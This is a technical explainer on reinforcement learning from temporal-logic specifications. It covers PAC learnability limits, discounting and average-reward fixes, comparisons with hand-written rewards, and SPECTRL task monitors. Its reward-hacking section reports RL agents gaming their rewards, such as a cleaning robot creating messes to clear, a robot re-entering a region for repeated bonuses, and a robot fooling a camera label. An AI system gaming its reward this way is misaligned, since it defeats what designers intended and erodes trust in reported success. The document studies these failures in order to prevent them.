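Two small changes to the example make going right optimal for the formula. Going left now occasionally fails for good, and at each step there is a tiny chance that a door opens from the waiting room to p. A robot that goes right is therefore certain to reach p eventually, though it may wait a very long time. But the returns barely change. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything from step 100 on adds less than 0.0003 to the return, and the door will almost certainly stay shut until then. If the changes are small enough, going left still has the higher return.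 Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the proof covers such rewards too.

Many designers would rather have the robot go left here, and would see no use in a policy that waits a million steps for a door. That policy still ranks first by satisfaction probability, which doesn't depend on how long the robot takes.

Alur and colleagues also consider reductions that change the environment, as the product MDP does. Learners usually return policies that are only nearly optimal, so a designer would want a "robust" reduction (unrelated to the robustness score), where a policy whose reward is close enough to the best also has close to the highest satisfaction probability. They prove that no such reduction to discounted rewards exists for safety or reachability if each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old one. They leave open whether one exists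 if a step in the new environment can use an unlimited number of steps in the old one.

The obstacle is that a tiny change in transition probabilities can cause a large change in satisfaction probability. Take a parked robot whose task is G ¬O. If it never moves, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into O at each step, it will eventually do so, so the satisfaction probability is 0. With a reward of −1 for entering O and γ = 0.99, the return changes only from 0 to about −0.0001.

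### What can any learner guarantee?

An algorithm could ignore rewards and learn from the formula directly. The usual standard for judging such algorithms is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must return a policy π that satisfies the formula almost as often as the best policy does, with high confidence:

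$$\Pr\Big[P_\varphi(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi'} P_\varphi(\pi') - \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Alur and colleagues use a version of the probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee called PAC-MDP. The algorithm keeps updating its policy and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produces a policy more than ε worse than optimal at most N times. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that none can exist for safety formulas, and the same holds for reachability.

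Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain the difficulty with a pair of three-state MDPs. In the robot example, each MDP is a building where the robot stands in a room with two buttons and must press one at every step. One button opens a door to q with probability p, and the other drops the robot into O with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The two buttons are swapped between the buildings. In either building, always pressing the button that opens the door succeeds with certainty.

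Any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. Until something happens, the buildings also produce identical data, so the algorithm can only guess, and in at least one building it guesses wrong at least half the time. The chance that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the failure probability below δ, the algorithm therefore needs

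$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, this means about 160 presses when p is 0.01, and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like, no fixed N is enough for every building.

Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on this example, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell. Their proof concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still learn quickly in a particular building. But a designer who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

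### Which formulas are learnable?

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true.

By this test, ¬O U q is not learnable. Entering q or O settles it, but the robot can stay outside both for any number of steps. With a deadline for reaching q, the formula becomes finitary. If the deadline is step 2, for example, it is

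$$q \vee \big(\neg O \wedge X(q \vee (\neg O \wedge X q))\big).$$

G ¬O isn't finitary either, but "no collision in the first 100 steps" is. Neither form of the robot's full task is finitary as written, but both become finitary when limited to an episode of fixed length.

To cover every formula that isn't finitary, the proof uses a pattern of labels that leads to one outcome if it repeats forever, but to the opposite outcome if the right continuation follows after any number of repetitions. For ¬O U q, the robot produces this pattern by staying outside both regions. The run fails if the robot stays there forever, but succeeds if it goes from there into q. Yang and colleagues attach such a pattern to the room with the buttons, so that learning the formula becomes as hard as finding the good button.

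*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general sufficient condition. Roughly, an objective is learnable if an algorithm can compute its value to any precision from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted return meets this condition because late rewards add very little to the total.

### Adding a deadline

The simplest fix is to put a deadline in the task and reward success without discounting. This assumes the designer knows how long the robot may take. The policy also needs the number of remaining steps as an input, because the best action can depend on it.

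The deadline becomes part of the task and can change which route is best. With 5 steps, the detour always fails, so the shortcut is the right choice, with a success probability of 0.8. With 10 or more, the detour always succeeds. Unlike a discount factor, a deadline makes this choice explicit in the specification. But a guarantee for a 200-step episode covers only those 200 steps, so a robot that learned to stay out of O for that long may still enter it at step 201.

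### Discounting only after success

Another approach is to let the discount depend on the state. Alur and colleagues discuss earlier work that uses two discount factors, both below 1, with the stronger discount in accepting states. This gives the right policy if the factors are close enough to 1, but how close they must be again depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) goes further and doesn't discount the time between accepting states at all. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step in an accepting state, and the discount applies only to those steps. For the until form, once the robot reaches "done" it stays there forever, so every successful run earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The shortcut then averages 8 and the detour 10, however long the detour is.

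They prove that the resulting policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most

$$2\log\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)\sup_{\pi} O_\pi,$$

where O_π is the average number of visits to accepting states on runs of π that fail. (This O has nothing to do with the region.) Under the until form, a failed run never reaches "done", so the bound is 0 for every γ between 0 and 1. Under the always form, the robot can spend a long time in "done" and then enter O. If failed runs average up to 100 such steps, the bound is about 2 for γ = 0.99, which guarantees nothing, and about 0.02 for γ = 0.9999. So the designer again needs to know something about the environment, this time because of the safety clause.

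If delay carries no penalty and the robot can wait safely, waiting one more step has the same estimated value as moving towards the goal. A policy that picks an action with the highest value may therefore wait forever, so the learner needs a way to break ties in favour of progress.

### Average reward

Averaging the reward over an infinite run also removes the advantage of arriving early. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step after it completes the until form. A successful run then averages 1 whether it took 2 steps or 10 to succeed, so the expected average is 0.8 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour. Alur and colleagues show that this works for all reachability tasks, and that a similar reward works for safety tasks. But for G F q, they prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels works in every environment. They left open whether the machine could be fitted to the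 states and actions of each environment.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that every LTL formula has a reward function for which the policy with the highest long-run average reward satisfies the formula most often. The reward function needs memory. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay where it is. Without memory, a car that never goes gets the same long-run average as one that goes once, because a finite trip doesn't change an infinite average. A reward machine that counts the visits can reward the two differently.

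The general construction uses loops in the product MDP that satisfy the formula if the robot stays in them forever. The reward machine gives 1 per step while the robot follows such a loop and 0 once it leaves. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine can be as small as the automaton for the formula. Otherwise it has to record every transition seen so far, which makes it exponentially large. A policy with near-optimal average reward also has a near-optimal probability of satisfying the formula. This is compatible with the impossibility result for discounted rewards, because average reward, like satisfaction probability, can jump when a transition probability changes slightly.

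To learn such a policy, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and the permitted error shrinks as k grows. In the example with two routes, the discount factor passes the threshold of 0.9725 in round 37. With probability 1, every policy is optimal from some round onward, but the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that round. The method assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can fully observe the state.

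### Using extra knowledge

PAC guarantees become possible again if the user knows something about the environment. In the room with two buttons, knowing that p is at least 0.01 would be enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes earlier algorithms that rely on knowledge of either the smallest nonzero transition probability or which transitions are possible.

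Their own algorithm needs the "ε-recurrence time" T. Under a fixed policy, a run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps needed, under the slowest policy, for the run to have visited every state in that set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. By then, the run's behaviour usually shows what it will do forever. The algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as a sure success, which encourages exploration. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with T and the size of the environment.

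The guarantee requires many samples even on a small problem. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where the agent has to keep visiting two cells without falling into a trap. The product MDP had 12 states, with 4 actions and T = 19. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a satisfaction probability within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. By their formula, the algorithm must sample a state-action pair about 71 million times before treating it as known. Training took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the formula probably gives a far larger number of samples than necessary.

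Exactly what the user knows matters a lot. If the user knew only that no possible move on this grid has a probability below 0.2, Perez and colleagues' bound for T would be about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, let the user set a limit ℓ on a policy's "expected conditional distance", which is its average number of steps to the goal, with runs that never arrive counted as 0. The user can choose ℓ without knowing the environment. The distance is 1.6 for the shortcut and 10 for the detour. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy among those within the limit. If ℓ is 10 or more, these include the policy that always takes the detour. If ℓ is smaller, the result is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only among policies that take the detour only sometimes or never.

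They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to this distance, which can be very large. If a robot must make ten successful moves in a row, each with probability one half, and returns to the start after every failure, it needs more than 1,000 steps on average.

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) shows how to turn such a limit into a deadline. The result is for two-player games, which include MDPs as the one-player case. If the distance is at most L, a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers the probability of reaching the goal by at most ε/2. For the detour, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 220 steps.

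### Guessing what the user doesn't know

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, take an algorithm that needs to know the smallest transition probability and run it in stages with guesses instead. The guess is 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the next, and so on, and the tolerance and permitted failure probability shrink at the same rate. Eventually the guess is low enough for the PAC guarantee to hold. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so there is a gap between the best of them and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any such policy within the tolerance of optimal must be optimal. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, so from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

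Palasamudram and colleagues call this stronger than the result of Le and colleagues, which they describe as convergence in value only, but Le and colleagues also prove that every policy is optimal from some round onward. The newer work adds an implementation and describes the stage at which this happens in terms of the environment's probabilities. In the worst case, that stage can come very late. For an MDP with four states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the lower bound on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and the tolerance falls below it only in stage 78.

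In practice, the policies improved much faster. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the success probability of the learned policy settled at a median of stage 2. But on the benchmark described in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best possible success probability began to converge only around stage 16. A user who relied on those bounds would have kept training long after the policy was good enough. The method builds an explicit model of a finite environment, and extending it to learners without such a model remains future work.

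## How do these rewards differ from hand-written ones?

A hand-written reward for a reach-avoid task usually combines a bonus for reaching the goal, a small charge for each step and a penalty for touching the hazard. Suppose the designer sets the bonus at 1 and the charge at 0.02, and still has to choose the penalty c, which the robot pays once in any run that touches the hazard. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so a robot that never moves loses 1. The short path takes 10 steps and goes through the hazard. A detour takes 40 steps, and the robot touches the hazard on 10 per cent of runs. Without discounting, the average returns are:

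| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Short path | 1 − 0.2 − c = 0.8 − c |
| Detour | 1 − 0.8 − 0.1c = 0.2 − 0.1c |
| Waiting | −1 |

The robot takes the detour only if the collision penalty c is between about 0.67 and 12. If c is lower, the robot drives through the hazard. If c is higher, it stays where it is, because even an occasional collision on the detour is penalized too heavily.

That range changes with the map. If the floor beside the hazard is slippery and the robot touches the hazard on half of its detours, c has to lie between 1.2 and 2.4. A designer who had chosen c = 1 now gets a robot that drives through the hazard, while c = 5 produces one that never leaves. In general, c must lie between 0.6/(1 − x) and 1.2/x, where x is the share of detours on which the robot touches the hazard. The two limits meet at x = ⅔, and for any larger x no penalty makes the detour the best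 choice.

A reward derived from the formula ¬O U goal, without discounting, gives 1 for completing the task. The short path and waiting both earn 0, and the detour earns 1 − x. The detour therefore earns the most whenever it has any chance of succeeding, and nobody has to choose c.

But c also let the designer rule out trips that were too dangerous. With c = 5, the robot refuses the detour once x exceeds 0.24. With the derived reward, it takes the detour even when x is 0.99, because a collision and a wait are equal failures under the formula. A designer who thinks some trips are too dangerous to attempt has to specify that separately, for instance with a limit on the collision rate.

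Designers can rarely calculate the right range for c, because they don't know the routes and risks in advance. They try a value, train the robot, watch what it does and try again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers described how they designed the rewards for eight publications on self-driving, and in all eight cases they had used some version of this trial and error. Of the ten papers it examines closely, only one fully described the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 paper by Serena Booth and colleagues, names two dangers of the practice in its subtitle, overfitting and invalid task specifications. The penalty of 5 is an example of overfitting, since it works on the map where the designer tuned it but immobilises the robot on the next one.

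### What the program takes over

The automaton takes over the record of completed steps as well as the penalty weight. When Li, Vasile and Belta wrote a conventional reward for visiting three goals in order, they had to manually add a vector that stored which goals the arm had already visited, so that the reward could favour the next one.

The automaton also stops the robot from collecting the same bonus twice. Suppose a hand-written reward gives 0.5 whenever the robot enters q and 1 when it reaches p afterwards, with the same penalty of 0.02 per step. A robot that completes the task in 20 steps gets 0.5 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.1. A robot that steps in and out of q for the whole episode enters it 25 times and gets 12.5 − 1 = 11.5. In the automaton, the bonus for q would be attached to the transition from "nothing reached" to "q reached", which can happen only once per run.

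This protection depends on where in the state machine the designer assigns rewards. The cart that stayed near region A and collected 2 points per step also had a state machine, but that machine gave rewards for remaining in a state.

### What the designer still writes

Someone has to choose the propositions and write the labelling function that detects whether each one is true. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods that use formal languages rely on a hand-made labelling function that reads this information from the simulator. Such a function would not work on a real robot with a camera, because there is no simulator to read from.

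With robustness scores, the designer also chooses the distance functions and their scales, and the scales can bring the penalty weight back. On the straight track, the bolder policy had a higher average score than the cautious one, 0.34 against 0.1, although it slid into O on 40 per cent of runs. Suppose the designer multiplies the score for staying out of O by k. The bolder policy's average becomes

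$$0.6 \times 0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.5k = 0.54 - 0.2k.$$

The cautious policy has a higher average score than the bolder one when k is above 2.2, and a lower one when k is below 2.2. Changing k doesn't change the sign of any score, so the same runs count as satisfying the formula on either side of that threshold, but the robot learns a different policy.

In an experiment on a real robot, Li, Vasile and Belta rescaled the gripper's scores by hand. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, a different scale from the distances in the task, and without rescaling the learner might have optimized only one part of the task. They left automatic rescaling to future work.

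The thresholds inside a formula need tuning as well. Singh and Saha trained a simulated one-legged hopper on a formula that required it to cover a distance ε within a short time while staying upright, and varied only ε:

| ε | Distance covered | Test runs that kept the safety clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 100 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 20.7 | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0 of 100 |
| 2 | about 0 | 0 of 100 |

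The safety clause was the same in all four formulas. Singh and Saha's explanation is that a demanding ε forces the hopper to jump forward so fast that it falls. But the failed hoppers covered no distance, so there may be another reason. In the standard version of this simulator, a fall ends the episode. If ε is so high that the early steps all earn negative rewards, falling at once may lose the least reward, just as driving into a hazard can when every step carries a penalty. Either way, choosing ε = 1 instead of 0.5 produces a robot that can't stand up, so this reward is about as sensitive to the designer's choices as a hand-written penalty.

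### Do derived rewards train better policies?

The most direct comparison with hand-written rewards is also one of the oldest. In 2016, Li, Vasile and Belta trained their simulated arm on two tasks: the one with a single goal and two round obstacles, and a harder one with three goals to visit in a fixed order and three obstacles. They compared the robustness score with two hand-written rewards. For the first task, the discrete one paid 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The continuous one was

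$$-c_1 d_g + c_2\,(d_{o_1} + d_{o_2}),$$

where d_g is the distance to the goal and the other distances are to the obstacles. They searched over a grid of values for the weights and reported the best result. Each combination ran with four random seeds, for 200 rounds of training on the first task and 500 on the second.

On the first task, the well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as the robustness score. On the second, the robustness score did much better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy because the arm rarely received any reward. This is plausible because the second task involves order and memory, which a weighted sum of distances expresses badly.

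However, they measured success in both tasks by the robustness score itself. They argue that the other two rewards have no fixed meaning until someone picks the weights. This is true, but using the robustness score still favours the policy that was trained on it. Counting successful runs would have been a fairer test.

In one experiment, a real Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster and let go at the right moment. After 80 rounds of training, the policy trained with the formula-based reward succeeded in all ten trials. With the hand-written reward, the robot did not learn when to open its gripper. The researchers tuned that reward's three weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long. The experiment therefore shows that the formula was easier to get right in limited time, but a better hand-written reward might also have worked.

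Later papers mostly compare derived rewards with each other. Singh and Saha used the simulator's own hand-written reward to grade finished policies for six robots, and their scoring rule came first for all six. The hopper earned 3,153, against 2,505 with the ordinary minimum. But they trained no robot on the hand-written reward. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) compared their method with reward machines that already used potential-based shaping, and with a simple reward of 1 for each step forward in the automaton. Over ten trials per setting, their method usually learned faster and completed the task more often, except in an office world with unreliable movement. They suspect that the robot there went to the nearest coffee machine and then had a longer trip. These results don't show whether a designer should replace a hand-written reward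 that already works.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. Li, Vasile and Belta present formal rewards partly as an answer to it. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up and learns to make messes so it can clear them up.

Errors can enter when the designer writes a formula to express an intention, or when a program turns that formula into a reward. A good derivation makes the second step reliable, within the limits that discounting and averaging impose. It can't check whether the formula matches the intention, because the program takes only the formula as input.

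Even the second step can fail when the program adds credit for partial progress. Kwon and colleagues give an example on a grid where a robot must collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Each flag moves the automaton one step closer to the end and earns 1, with γ = 0.9. One policy takes the blue flag after 10 steps and runs out of time before it gets to the orange one. Another takes the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, which completes the task. Their returns are

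$$0.9^{9} \approx 0.39 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} \approx 0.34,$$

so the policy that fails earns more. The designer could try to hurry the robot along with a charge for each step that makes no progress. In their version, the two policies then earn about −1.15 and −1.33. A third policy, which heads straight for the forbidden yellow flag, earns −0.69 and comes out best, because the collision ends the episode after 5 steps and the charges stop.

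Potential-based shaping would have avoided this, since it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But Kwon and colleagues want the robot to get as far as it can even when the whole task is impossible, so they keep the progress rewards and adjust them during training. If the robot completes the task too rarely, the program raises the reward for the stage it hasn't managed yet. In the example, a single adjustment raises the reward for the second flag from 1 to 101, and the policy that completes the task now earns 13.85 against 0.39. They prove that after some number of adjustments, an optimal policy gets as far as any policy can. The designer now also has to choose the size of each adjustment.

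It is harder to ensure that the formula expresses what the designer intended. One problem is vacuous satisfaction, where a run makes the formula true without doing the intended task. Suppose the designer wants the robot to deliver something from q to p and writes G(q → F p), "whenever the robot is in q, it eventually gets to p". A robot that never goes to q, such as one parked elsewhere, satisfies this formula with probability 1. No learner can do better, so nothing in the training curve will look wrong. The formula needs a second clause, F q, to make the robot go to q.

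Wrong labels can also let a robot earn reward without doing the task. Suppose a camera system detects region q by its red floor, and also reports "in q" when the robot parks with its lens against a red box. A robot that learns by trial and error has a good chance of discovering this, and driving to the box may be quicker than driving to q. The automaton will then record that the robot has reached q and track the rest of the task from that incorrect state.

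Li, Klassen and colleagues tested two ways of learning rewards in a simulated room with two drawers and three boxes. They first trained a neural network to predict the rewards for whole tasks from recorded examples. On all three tasks, a policy trained on those predictions earned a high predicted return but a true return of zero. A second network learned only to recognise single propositions, such as "the robot is holding the red box", and a reward machine computed the rewards from those. This approach succeeded in 61 per cent of test runs when the task was to find and lift the green box. When the task was to hold up the red box as long as possible, it earned about 1,540 points, twice as many as the best recorded example.

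So learning the propositions and leaving the logic to the machine helps, at least when examples of whole tasks are scarce. Li, Klassen and colleagues still list reward hacking among the limitations, because a formal language is unambiguous only if its propositions have agreed meanings.

Robustness scores add another problem because they reward the robot for satisfying the formula by a wider margin. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, mention a robot that reaches its target and then moves far away to increase its safety margin. Their method trains a policy for whatever part of the formula remains. Under F p ∧ G ¬O, only the safety clause remains once the robot has been to p, and the score for that clause is highest far from any obstacle. If p is a landing spot, a quadcopter can touch down and fly off again while still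 satisfying the formula, even if its owner wanted it to stay there.

Sharpless and colleagues point out that a designer can replace the distances with any other measurement that changes sign at the same place. If the safety score is the same everywhere outside O, the robot gains nothing by moving farther from O. They mostly used such yes-or-no measurements in their own experiments, although these provide less of the guidance that made scores attractive. If the owner wanted the robot to end up in p and stay there, the formula was wrong and should have been F G p.

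### Mistakes in writing formulas

Even specialists write formulas that differ from their own description of the task. For the three-goal task, Li, Vasile and Belta wanted the arm not to go back to a goal it had already visited, and for each goal g they wrote

$$G\,(g \rightarrow X\,G\,\neg g).$$

This formula requires the arm to stay outside the goal region g after its first step inside. An arm that spends two steps in a row in the region violates the formula, even though it never left and returned. A formula closer to their description is G((g ∧ X ¬g) → X G ¬g), which forbids the arm from being in the region again only after it has left.

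The same paper contains an error of the kind that automatic derivation prevents. In the toaster task, the gripper must never touch the table or the toaster. The scoring rules give this clause the smaller of the two scores for staying clear, but the printed reward uses the larger. With the larger score, the clause would be negative only if the gripper were inside both objects at once, so a collision with just one would not be penalized. The error may be only in the printed formula, since a program generated the reward used in training, but a designer who typed that formula in by hand would have had a robot with no working safety clause.

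### Repairing a specification automatically

Some specifications express the right idea too coarsely for the robot to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present a program called AutoSpec that looks for such faults and tightens the specification. It works with SPECTRL, where every task breaks down into reach-avoid steps. When the policy for one step succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries a series of repairs until one helps. In small tests on a floor of nine rooms and similar layouts, each with a deliberate fault, the success rates changed as follows:

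| Fault | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | Keep only the part around states that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route goes through a dangerous passage | Avoid the area around the last ten states of failed runs | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
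| Some starting states can't lead to the goal | Keep only the side of the region where runs succeed | 40% | 80% |

If none of these works, AutoSpec searches for another way to the goal through regions already in the specification. The change in the last row of the table can help if the robot reaches the starting region during the task, because an earlier policy can learn to enter it on the good side. If the robot begins in that region, the change doesn't help when someone puts it down on the bad side.

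On a floor of 100 rooms with several alternative routes, the success rate rose from near 0 to about 60 per cent. In randomly generated layouts, it was about 60 per cent with the repairs and 20 per cent without them, but the repairs increased average training time from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with a learner that spread its effort over all the steps at once, several steps never succeeded, so AutoSpec could not repair anything.

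Every run that satisfies a specification repaired by AutoSpec provably satisfies the original too. This is the right guarantee for a safety clause, because a repair can enlarge the area to avoid but can't shrink it. It also means that AutoSpec can't correct a formula that forbids too much. If the formula forbids too little, a repair might happen to exclude the unwanted runs, but AutoSpec searches for specifications that are easier to learn and has no information about what the designer meant.

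### Formulas written by language models

A designer who finds temporal logic difficult can ask a language model to write the formula. Li, Klassen and colleagues show that GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, could already turn plain-English descriptions of rewards into reward machines without examples. People who would never write an automaton themselves can therefore use formal rewards.

The model still has to work from an English instruction, which can be ambiguous. "Reach q, then p, while avoiding O" fits both the always form and the until form, and skill at logic can't determine which one the quadcopter's owner wants. The owner can settle this without knowing any logic, either by answering a question from the model or by judging a short run on which the two forms disagree, such as one where the robot finishes and then enters O.

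The same kind of check works for any reward, however the designer arrived at it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares how a person ranks different collections of runs with how the reward ranks them. A low value would expose the parked robot that satisfies G(q → F p), but only if someone thought to include it among the runs. The metric can also mislead the designer if the person's rankings don't reflect what they really want.

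## How does a compositional specification language carry a safety clause?

In a compositional language such as SPECTRL, developed by Jothimurugan and colleagues, the designer builds a long task out of short ones and attaches the safety clause to whichever part of the task it should cover. SPECTRL has no construct for patrolling forever, so a robot can finish every SPECTRL task. The designer has to place the safety clause carefully, because in some positions it forbids almost nothing.

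### The four constructs

SPECTRL starts from predicates, which are statements about a single state, such as "in q" or "outside O". The designer can join predicates with "and" and "or" but can't negate them, so "avoid O" has to be a predicate of its own. Four constructs turn predicates into tasks:

| Construct | A run satisfies it when | Score of the run |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true in some state | the highest score of b in any state |
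| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b is true in every state | the smaller of φ's score and the lowest score of b |
| φ₁; φ₂ | the run splits into two parts, where the first satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂ | the smaller of the two parts' scores, for the best split |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of them | the larger of the two scores |

These definitions are from Jothimurugan's doctoral thesis, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which changes one detail of the original paper. In the paper, the checks stop one step before the end, so a robot that enters O on its last step still satisfies "ensuring avoid O".

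The robot's task becomes

(achieve q; achieve p) ensuring avoid O.

On a finite run, this has the same meaning as the always form, so the safety clause still applies after p.

The designer also supplies a score for each predicate, which must be positive exactly when the predicate is true. For reaching a target, Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 minus the distance to it, which gives 1 − |x − 1| for q on the straight track. For "avoid O" they suggest the distance to O. That distance is 0 everywhere inside O, so it detects a violation but doesn't measure how severe it is. The examples below use the earlier score of 8 − x, which is negative inside O.

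### The task monitor and its safety register

Because a score alone gives the policy no memory, SPECTRL compiles the formula into a task monitor, which is an automaton with registers that store real numbers. For the running example, the monitor has four states:

| State | Meaning | Condition for moving on | Register update |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | q not yet reached | the robot is in q | x_q ← score of q |
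| m₂ | q reached | x_q and x_O are both above 0 | none |
| m₃ | on the way to p | the robot is in p | x_p ← score of p |
| m₄ | done | | |

The register x_O carries the safety clause. It starts at infinity, and at every step the monitor applies the update

$$x_O \leftarrow \min(x_O,\ \text{score of "avoid O"}).$$

After the first step, x_O equals the robot's first safety margin, and from then on it can only stay the same or fall. When the run ends in m₄, the reward is min(x_q, x_p, x_O). (The original example also has a fuel limit, which gets its own register and enters the reward in the same way.)

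Here is a run on the track, where q extends from 0 to 2, p from 5 to 7, and O is everything beyond 8:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Margin to O | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| x_O | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| x_q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitor state | m₁ | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | m₄ |

If the episode ends here, the reward is min(1, 1, 2) = 1. If it continues for one more step and the robot rolls on to 8.5, the registers keep updating in m₄, so x_O and the reward both fall to −0.5. The monitor works without a "violated" state because nothing the robot does later can raise x_O again.

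Taking the minimum brings back the shadowing problem. On this track x_q and x_p never exceed 1, so staying more than one metre from O adds nothing to the reward. Once the robot has passed within 0.3 metres of O, it has no reason to stay farther away for the rest of the run.

### Choosing when a step is done

At step 1 in the table, the robot was already in q with a score of 0.5. If the monitor had moved to m₂ then, x_q and the final reward would both have stayed at 0.5. By waiting one step, the robot earned a reward of 1. The monitor allows either choice because it can always stay in its current state, even when the condition for moving on holds.

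Each action the policy chooses consists of a movement and a monitor transition. SPECTRL trains one small neural network per monitor state. The network receives the robot's state and the registers, and returns one movement, plus a rating for each transition. The program then takes the highest-rated transition whose condition holds.

A run satisfies the specification exactly when some sequence of monitor transitions gives it a positive reward. A policy that chooses the wrong transitions, for example by committing to the wrong branch of an "or", may therefore get no positive reward for a run that satisfies the specification. But no choice of transitions can give a positive reward to a run that violates it.

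The check in m₂ stops a robot that entered O on its way to q from going any further. This check is stricter than the general construction requires. The general construction joins the two steps before adding the safety clause, so it would check only x_q at this point, and the collision would affect only the final reward.

### Credit for unfinished runs

A run that doesn't reach m₄ has a reward of −∞, which tells the learner nothing about how to improve. SPECTRL replaces it with a shaped reward. If the run ends in an unfinished monitor state m, it earns

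$$\max_{i \le j < T} \alpha(s_j, m, v_j) \;+\; 2C_u\,(d_m - D) \;+\; C_\ell.$$

A run that ends in m₄ keeps its original reward. The first term measures how close the robot came to leaving m, where α is the score of the condition for moving on, v_j holds the registers at step j, i is the step at which the monitor entered m for good, and T is the end of the run. In the second term, d_m is the number of transitions on the longest path from the start to m, and D is the largest value of d_m over all monitor states. Each completed stage therefore adds 2C_u, where C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α. The last term, C_ℓ, is lower than every possible reward in m₄, which keeps all unfinished runs below all finished ones.

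Suppose the track runs from 0 to 10. The condition for leaving m₁ can then score as low as −8, so C_u = 8. The final reward can't fall below −2, so C_ℓ = −3 is low enough, and D = 3.

| Run | Ends in | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at position 3 | m₁ | −1 − 48 − 3 = −52 |
| Visits q, then stops at position 4 | m₃ | −1 − 16 − 3 = −20 |
| Visits the centres of q and p, then slides half a metre into O | m₄ | −0.5 |
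| Visits the centres of q and p and stays clear of O | m₄ | 1 |

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run has a higher original reward than another, it has a higher shaped reward too. They also prove that an unfinished run in a later stage never earns less than one in an earlier stage.

This order ranks the robot that finishes but hits O well above the robot that stops safely at position 4. Both runs violate the formula. The original reward was −0.5 for the first and −∞ for the second, and the shaping preserves that ranking. While the robot is in m₃, its partial credit depends only on how close it gets to p, so a robot that gets stuck after passing through O earns the same credit as one that stayed outside O and got equally close.

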